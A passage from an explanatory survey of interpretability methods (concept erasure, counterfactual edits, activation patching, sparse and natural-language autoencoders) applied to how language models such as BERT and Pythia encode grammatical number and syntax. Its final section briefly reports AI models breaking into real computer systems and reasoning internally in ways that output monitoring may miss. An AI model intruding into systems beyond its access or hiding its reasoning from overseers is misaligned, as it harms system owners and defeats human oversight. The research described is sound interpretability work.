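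Nonlinear classifiers are a bigger problem. If a label depends on whether two numbers match, the average vector can be the same for each label from the start. LEACE would then change nothing, but the next layer of a network could still compute the label. In one comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), classifiers identified a two-valued property 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where chance is 50%. Methods designed for nonlinear erasure reduced this to about 54%, but performance on another task fell by about two points. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the vector, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

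### Amnesic probing with better tools

In 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*). Word accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. The table gives the accuracy afterwards, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses.

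| Property removed | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones in two of the three cases, so the experiment would have been uninformative about those properties. With the other methods, removing the property always did more damage than the random control. The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effects are much smaller. Removing dependency relations, for example, causes a drop of roughly 7 to 15 points instead of 85. The damage again fell mainly on function words. Mean projection and LEACE still differ by 3 to 7 points, so even with these careful methods,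 the estimate of how much a property matters depends on the method used.

Because LEACE removes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE one layer at a time, using the states produced by the earlier edits, because each edit changes the next layer's input. They then measured how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the bits per byte when each token is predicted from its overall frequency alone.

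| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. The comparison with random directions supports this claim, but the effect is suspiciously large. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic of a text to predict words better than word frequencies alone would. Pythia 12B did worse than word frequencies, so the edits probably damaged more than the target. An older erasure method increased prediction error even further in every model.

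### Following number from subject to verb

Models use many properties to predict words in general, so a loss of accuracy is hard to trace to one of them. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that requires grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT preferred "goes" to "go." They then used INLP to erase number from BERT's representation of either the subject or the hidden verb.

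Erasing number from BERT's representation of the subject hurt agreement only when it was done in layers up to the eighth, while erasing it at the verb's position hurt agreement only after the ninth. This makes sense if BERT passes on the subject's number in the earlier layers and no longer uses it at the subject after that. Probes could still decode number from the subject almost perfectly in every layer, including the last ones, where it apparently is no longer used.

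The researchers also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Removing directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject, and removing directions learned from nouns had little effect at the verb. A probe trained on both together still scored almost perfectly, which would have hidden this difference.

One experiment blocked attention between positions to trace how number gets from the subject to the verb. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when attention to the subject was blocked from the verb's position, but by up to 40% when it was blocked from all positions. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

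### Changing a property instead of erasing it

Erasure can leave a hidden state that makes no grammatical sense, such as one for an English noun that is neither singular nor plural. For this reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for properties that can be absent, such as a symptom in a medical text. The alternative is to change the property's value. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara give the example of moving the vector for "cat" toward the plural and checking whether the model then predicts "are" instead of "is."

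Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, developed such a method, called AlterRep. It uses INLP to find a set of directions $w$, each of length 1, but changes the parts of $h$ along them instead of deleting them. With $h_N$ for what INLP would leave behind, the two edited versions are

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_w |w^\top h|\, w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_w |w^\top h|\, w.$$

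All the probes classify $h^{+}$ as having the property and $h^{-}$ as lacking it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, the singular version of "keys" in the example above is $(0.8, -0.6) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.4, -2.2)$. Its score is −2 instead of 2, and the remaining component, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is unchanged.

The researchers applied AlterRep to relative clauses, as in "The skater the officers love [blank] happy." The missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love" and should agree with "skater." If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb, then editing the hidden state at the blank to encode "inside the clause" should make BERT choose a verb that agrees with "officers." They learned the directions used for the edit from sentences with only past-tense verbs, whose forms don't show number, so the edit was unlikely to change number directly.

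In BERT-base, applying the edit in the middle layers raised the probability of the wrong verb form, by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7. The opposite edit, toward "outside the clause," lowered it by at most 2 points, from only 8%. In sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the probability fell by up to 16 points. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause, and edits along random directions showed no meaningful pattern.

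Probes could decode clause boundaries in every layer of BERT, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect. That effect is better evidence that the model uses the encoded structure than a drop in accuracy would be, because random damage would be unlikely to produce errors only in the sentences where grammar predicts them. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding is partly shared across types.

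Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the whole parse of an ambiguous sentence. "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling" can continue with "were," if she saw them both falling, or with "was," if "the dog" starts a new clause. The researchers trained structural probes and then adjusted the hidden states $h$ in small steps to make the probe $f$ predict a chosen parse $t$:

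$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \nabla_h \mathcal{L}\big(f(h),\, t\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden states raises the probe's error fastest, so the update moves them in the opposite direction with step size $\eta$. The probe's weights stay fixed.

In BERT-large, edits based on tree distance had the predicted effect. With a three-layer distance probe, editing any of layers 4 to 21 toward the plural parse made plural verbs more likely than editing toward the singular parse did. A second set included sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet [blank] ran," where the blank takes an adverb such as "suddenly" under one parse and a new subject such as "she" under the other. These sentences gave similar results in layers 5 to 19. Edits based on tree depth had no consistent effect, although the depth probes also scored well.

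The nonlinear distance probes changed BERT's predictions more reliably than the linear one. A weak probe helps avoid memorization, but it may miss part of the structure that the model uses. A more flexible probe also gives the edit more ways to change the output by accident, though accidental changes would not normally favor the verb that the chosen parse requires.

The same method failed on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. For "The girl saw the boy with the telescope," the choice of parse had little consistent effect on the model's answer about who had the telescope. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use syntax for such questions, but acknowledge that the failure does not prove it.

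### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) extended these experiments beyond BERT in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They located the units most responsive to 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven open-weight models. They found that these units causally support the models' performance on grammar, and that different kinds of agreement share many of them.

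*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing number features from plural subjects makes Pythia-70M produce singular verbs, and vice versa. Because the effects were not symmetrical, the paper infers that the model marks either singular or plural, but not both. If so, erasing number may be less artificial than it seems, because a noun without the marker would have the other number.

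Artificial languages allow a stricter test because researchers know exactly what the task requires. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models trained on sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to identify the last open bracket. Probes could decode this bracket, along with nesting depth and the distance between brackets. Removing depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed it. Structural probes also measure depth and distance in sentences.

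*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit by taking the harmonic mean of how completely it changes the target property and how well it preserves other properties. An edit that does nothing would therefore get a low score, even though it preserves every other property. By this measure, a new method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) beat AlterRep and two other methods in nearly all its tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Pythia-70M. But much of the score comes from probes, so, like the steering results from the 25-model study, a high score alone can't show that a model uses the property.

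### Removing the wrong information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP can remove a different property from the one researchers intended. They prove that a probe can rely partly on correlated features even when the property's own features would give it 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. Four invented texts show how this happens. Suppose a model labels texts using only the first feature, and researchers want to remove negation, which the second feature encodes.

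| Text | Feature for the model's task | Feature for negation | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| With negation | −1 | 3 | (−2, 2) |
| Without negation | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Without negation | 1 | −3 | (2, −2) |

The sign of the second feature alone identifies negation, with a margin of 1. But a probe that adds the two features has a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, so training will produce that probe instead. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), and the model's accuracy falls because it can no longer label two of the four texts, even though it never used negation.

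Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They trained models on data in which the property never varied, so it could not help the models predict the label, and then applied INLP. When negation correlated with the correct label in the data used for removal, an inference classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

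The newer methods avoid this failure. In the invented example, the first feature has the same average with and without negation, so mean projection and LEACE would change only the second. But if two properties also differ in their averages, as part of speech and word meaning often do, any method that equalizes the means has to remove some of both. Comparing with random directions doesn't help, because random directions rarely contain a correlated property.

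Two of the experiments above include better checks for unintended damage. Lasri and colleagues found that edits using directions learned from verbs did no harm when applied to nouns, so the edits were not damaging the model in general. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back after the removal and retrained its output layer. With INLP, accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency relations, so INLP had also removed something else. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated this with mean projection and LEACE, accuracy rose to almost 97% for all three properties. Full recovery is encouraging but not conclusive, because the retrained layer can learn to make up for other damage.

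### Hidden states the model never produces

An edited vector may be unlike anything the model would compute from real text. AlterRep's main experiments used $\alpha = 4$, which would move "keys" in the two-number example from (2, 1) to (−4, −7). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such departures are common across many methods. They can be harmless if the unusual part of the vector does not affect later layers. But they can also activate a "hidden pathway," which produces the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A successful edit would then be misleading evidence about how the model works.

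*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is hard to rule out because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason. Researchers can at least vary the strength of the edit, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for AlterRep with similar results, and test sentences in which the edit should have no effect. They can also copy a hidden state from another real sentence, as Chen and Chin did with "think" and "expect." The copied state is natural, but it may still be unusual in its new context, and it also carries over everything else it encodes about the other word.

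### Recovery in later layers

Removing a property from one layer may have little effect because later layers can restore it, either from other words or from nonlinear traces in the edited vector. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing coarse part-of-speech information from one BERT layer and training new probes on the layers above, with the words visible. Probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal when the information was removed from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below when it was removed higher up.

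A small effect from editing a single early layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property. Concept scrubbing prevents later layers from restoring the property in linear form, but repeated edits also do more damage, as the results for Pythia 12B suggest. Similarly, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful nonlinear edits may remove a property more completely but also disturb more of the vector, which makes a change in behavior harder to interpret.

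## What do circuits and learned features add?

Research on circuits and learned features shows which parts of a model affect its choice of verb and what those parts respond to, neither of which a probe's score shows. Researchers trace a circuit by changing a model's components, such as its attention heads, and following the effects. To get learned features, they train a second network, without labels, to break hidden states into parts, then work out what each part stands for. These features can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, which a probe trained only to find grammatical number would miss. In subject–verb agreement, the best-studied case, researchers can now follow information about the plural from the noun to the verb in a small model, but they still can't say how the model identifies the subject.

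### Attention heads and grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Kevin Clark and colleagues compared all 144 attention heads of BERT-base with the syntax trees of newspaper sentences. For each word, they took the word a head weighted most and checked whether the tree linked the two. For each grammatical relation, the table compares the best head with the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word."

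| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No single head produces anything like a full parse, but several each specialize in a single relation. Choosing the best of 144 heads raises the score slightly, but not enough to explain a 47-point lead over the rule for direct objects. For subjects, the relation that matters for agreement, the best head beats its rule by only 13 points.

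The attention heads learned these patterns without any training on parse trees, so the patterns can't have been learned by a probe instead. But a large attention weight doesn't show what information a head moves or whether the prediction depends on it. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a component's effect by copying its state from one run of the model into another. For agreement, it works as follows:

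1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and store its internal states.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet."
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one state with the stored one from the same place in the first run.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" toward "are."

Let $y = \ln\big(P(\text{are})/P(\text{is})\big)$. The effect of the patch, as a share of the full difference between the two sentences, is

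$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{singular}}}{y_{\text{plural}} - y_{\text{singular}}}.$$

Suppose $y$ is 2 for the plural sentence and −2 for the singular one. These invented results show how patching locates information.

| State copied from the plural sentence | $y$ after the patch | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| First noun, early layer | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| "cabinet," early layer | −2.0 | 0 |
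| First noun, late layer | −1.8 | 0.05 |
| "cabinet," late layer | 1.6 | 0.90 |

In this model, the information that the first noun is plural would move from that noun to "cabinet" somewhere between the two layers. Researchers could then patch individual attention heads in the layers between to find the ones that move it. The components with large effects and the connections between them form the circuit.

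Unlike most erasure methods, patching needs no probe. But it copies every difference between the two sentences, so the sentences should differ only in the property under study.

Matthew Finlayson and colleagues (2021) used an early version of patching in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed single neurons in GPT-2 and two other kinds of transformer to the values they take when the subject has the opposite grammatical number. The models had one mechanism for agreement when the verb was right next to its subject and another when the two were separated. The models also used similar neurons for sentences with similar structures. But if information about number is spread across hundreds of neurons, patching them one at a time can miss most of the effect.

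### Patching a single direction

Researchers can instead patch one direction in the hidden state, which may involve every neuron a little. If $a$ is a direction of length 1, and $h'$ is the hidden state from the other sentence, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \big(a^\top h' - a^\top h\big)\,a.$$

In the two-number example used earlier for erasure, "keys" was (2, 1), "key" was (1, −2) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). "Keys" scores 2 along the direction and "key" scores −1, so the edit turns (2, 1) into $(2, 1) - 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, -1.4)$. The edited vector scores −1, the same as "key", and its component perpendicular to the direction is unchanged.

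In *CausalGym* (2024), Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts compared several ways to choose the direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One method used the weights of a linear probe. Another, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the direction until swapping it changes the model's next word as intended. DAS changed the models' behavior more than any other method, including the probe, so the direction that best separates singular from plural does not necessarily have the most influence on the output.

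DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the effect that the benchmark measures. Like a powerful probe, it might also learn a connection that the model didn't already have. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's, that replaces the grammatical continuations with arbitrary words.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) uses DAS to compare constructions. In "I know what the man built," the filler "what" belongs in the gap after "built," so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man built" still needs an object. Swapping the model's activations along the right direction between these two sentences should change whether it predicts an object.

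The researchers tested whether a direction learned from some constructions, such as questions, also works in others, such as relative clauses. It generally did, which is evidence that the models handle these constructions with shared mechanisms, as most linguistic theories would suggest. How well it worked also depended on the type of filler, the surrounding context and the construction's frequency, which those theories mostly leave out. Ordinary probes could show that a filler is decodable in both constructions, but not that the same direction affects the output in both.

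### Sparse autoencoders

Before researchers can patch a direction, they have to decide what to look for. They can study single neurons without making that decision, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a short list of features. In one common version,

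$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d.$$

The vector $z$ has many times more entries than $h$, but TopK keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild the hidden state from only $k$ directions, for example 32. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what it stands for.

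Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) built agreement circuits from such features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They estimated the effect of patching each feature and kept those with the largest effects. About 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behavior on agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, some early features marked the subject's number and others marked the start of the clause. Later features carried the number to the end of the clause and promoted the matching verb form.

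In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, whose first words suggest the wrong structure. In "After the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted," and then find that it is the subject of "ran." Many of the features that determined the model's preferred continuation were syntactic, but some reflected shallow cues. Most active features fit one reading and some fit the other, so the model represented both readings at once. A probe that outputs a single parse tree could not show this, because a tree represents only one reading.

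Hanna and Mueller also found that models did not reuse these features to answer questions about the sentences. Tucker and colleagues similarly found that BERT's answers to questions barely changed when they altered the parse encoded in the model. A circuit for predicting the next word may therefore explain little about how the same model answers a question.

### Do the features improve on probes?

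Learned features have not proved better than ordinary probes at detecting properties for which labels exist. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which meaningful features ought to help, such as very few examples or incorrect labels. Classifiers built on the features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simple baselines were also about as good as the features at exposing misleading patterns and poor labels in the data.

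Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, describes a related problem in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and, in the first half of the year, mainly tried to improve their reconstruction scores. He says he learned little from that work, and more once the team began testing what the features were useful for.

Some researchers now question whether a trained dictionary of features is necessary. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in large models are understandable on their own, and that ordinary problems, most of them fixable, made the early image models look tangled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. But classifiers trained on labeled examples usually detected harmful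 text better than neurons did, so labels still help when they are available.

### How plurals reach the verb

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, from November 2026, traces agreement in more detail. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M's word vectors and on the outputs of all its attention and feed-forward layers. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained autoencoders only on the word vectors, so the complete circuits come only from Pythia-70M, the smallest of the three models.

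They measured the model's preference across 367 pairs of verb forms because using only "has" and "have", which also form the perfect (as in "has eaten"), could confuse number with tense. To find relevant features, they first looked for ones whose strengths hardly overlapped between singular and plural sentences. They then copied each feature's strength from one sentence to its partner and kept the feature if this produced more than 20% of the difference in verb preference.

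To save time, they used gradients to choose which features to patch. This method estimates the effect of a large change from that of a tiny one, and it proved unreliable. In one sentence type, it found only one of three noun features that had strong effects when patched. It also missed features in the larger models, where they had to patch every word-vector feature. Marks and colleagues also relied on gradient-based estimates, so their circuits may lack some components.

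Nearly all the noun features marked plurals. The table shows the effect of the strongest one in each model's word vectors, for sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees."

| Model | Plural sentence given the singular value | Singular sentence given the plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia-70M, a feature near the output makes singular verbs more likely by default, and a plural subject suppresses it. The researchers conclude that singular is the unmarked number in all three models they studied, as many linguists believe it is in human languages.

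The evidence is stronger for Pythia and Gemma than for Llama, where adding the plural had a larger effect than removing it. The autoencoder may also be partly responsible for the pattern. It can use only a few features for each vector, so it can use fewer by having a feature for the plural and none for the more common singular. It would then find mostly plural features even in a model that represents singular and plural equally.

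Plural information reached the verb by three routes.

| Route | Where the model uses it |
|---|---|
| No transfer between words | The verb directly follows its subject |
| One step, from the subject to the last word before the verb | Other words separate the subject and verb |
| Two steps, through the word right after the subject, such as "that" | Other words separate the subject and verb |

The first route and the two longer ones resemble the two mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues had found. The two-step route works partly through inhibition. At "that," a feature associated with singular subjects inhibits a later feature for plural verbs. A plural subject weakens the singular-subject feature, so the plural-verb feature can become active.

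The two-step route also helps explain a common agreement error. After "The lawyers that the minister," the next verb should be singular, to agree with "minister." But Pythia-70M copies the plural feature from "lawyers" onto all the words in the clause, including "minister." Removing that feature from "minister" increased the model's preference for singular verbs. The route transmits plurals more strongly than singulars, which would explain why the model has less difficulty with "The lawyer that the ministers."

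Editing a feature can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that feature for the task. Setting one feature to a high value at the end of "The man that the dog sees" made plural verbs much more likely. In unedited sentences, however, the feature's strength depended on the noun inside the clause ("dog") and not on the main subject ("man"), so the model did not normally use it for this kind of agreement. The researchers therefore also required a feature to vary in ordinary sentences as their explanation predicted.

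The noun features divided plurals by meaning. One responded most strongly to words for people, such as "farmers" and "children," another mostly to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "screws," and a third to words connected with art and religion. A probe with only the labels "singular" and "plural" would have merged these groups. The feature for plural verbs also promoted "sont" in French and "são" in Portuguese, both meaning "they are."

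Some of these divisions may come from the autoencoders. The researchers suspect that the autoencoders split single features into several, because some features behaved almost identically. In the relative-clause sentences, the separate effects of Pythia's eight word-vector features add up to 3.6 times the full difference between singular and plural, so the features must overlap or depend on each other.

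Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are meaningful either. Autoencoders explained about as much of the variance in an untrained Pythia-70M as in the trained one, so the evidence for the features has to come from their effects on the verb.

The circuits also leave out how the model finds the subject, which is the step closest to parsing. An attention head computes a query vector for the current word and a key vector for each earlier word, and gives more weight to words whose keys match the query. The researchers expected to find matching "subject" features in the query and key that would direct attention to the right noun. In one important head, 11.0% of the features disrupted the transfer of number by more than half when removed from the query, compared with 11.6% of random directions. We therefore know much more about how this model moves the subject's number than about how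 it finds the subject.

### Describing hidden states in plain text

Someone still has to interpret every feature of a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with a written description. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one hidden state and describes it in a few short passages. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction $\hat{h}$, measured by

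$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pair first learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers can also edit the descriptions to try to change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, then used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited descriptions into vectors. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. At sufficient strength, the model stopped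 ending its line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house," though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

Several of the earlier doubts about probes apply to these descriptions:

- **Learning the task itself:** The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can infer things the hidden state doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility and expect it to be less of a problem for linear probes. If a description calls "keys" a plural subject, the verbalizer may have worked that out from its own knowledge of English.
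- **Decodable or used:** As with a probe, only an intervention, such as the one with the rhyme, can show that the model uses what a description mentions.
- **Missing information:** A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. Inflection can depend on a small share of the variance, as it does in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a description could omit it at little cost.

The descriptions also contain false statements about the text, at a rate that stayed about the same during training. For example, when given a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighboring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers can check statements about the text against the text, but they have no such check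 for statements about what the model is planning.

The Jacobian lens, another recent Anthropic method, leaves less room for invention because it reads concepts from hidden states with a single linear map at each layer. It builds each map by averaging Jacobians, which describe how small changes in one vector affect another, over many positions in text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results for a version that discards noisy positions and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

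### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

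Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch unwanted behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as its models breaking into real computer systems, which often means finding out what a model represented internally when it acted. The team still does some basic research, but its main aim is no longer to decompose models completely, as the work on agreement circuits tries to do on a small scale.
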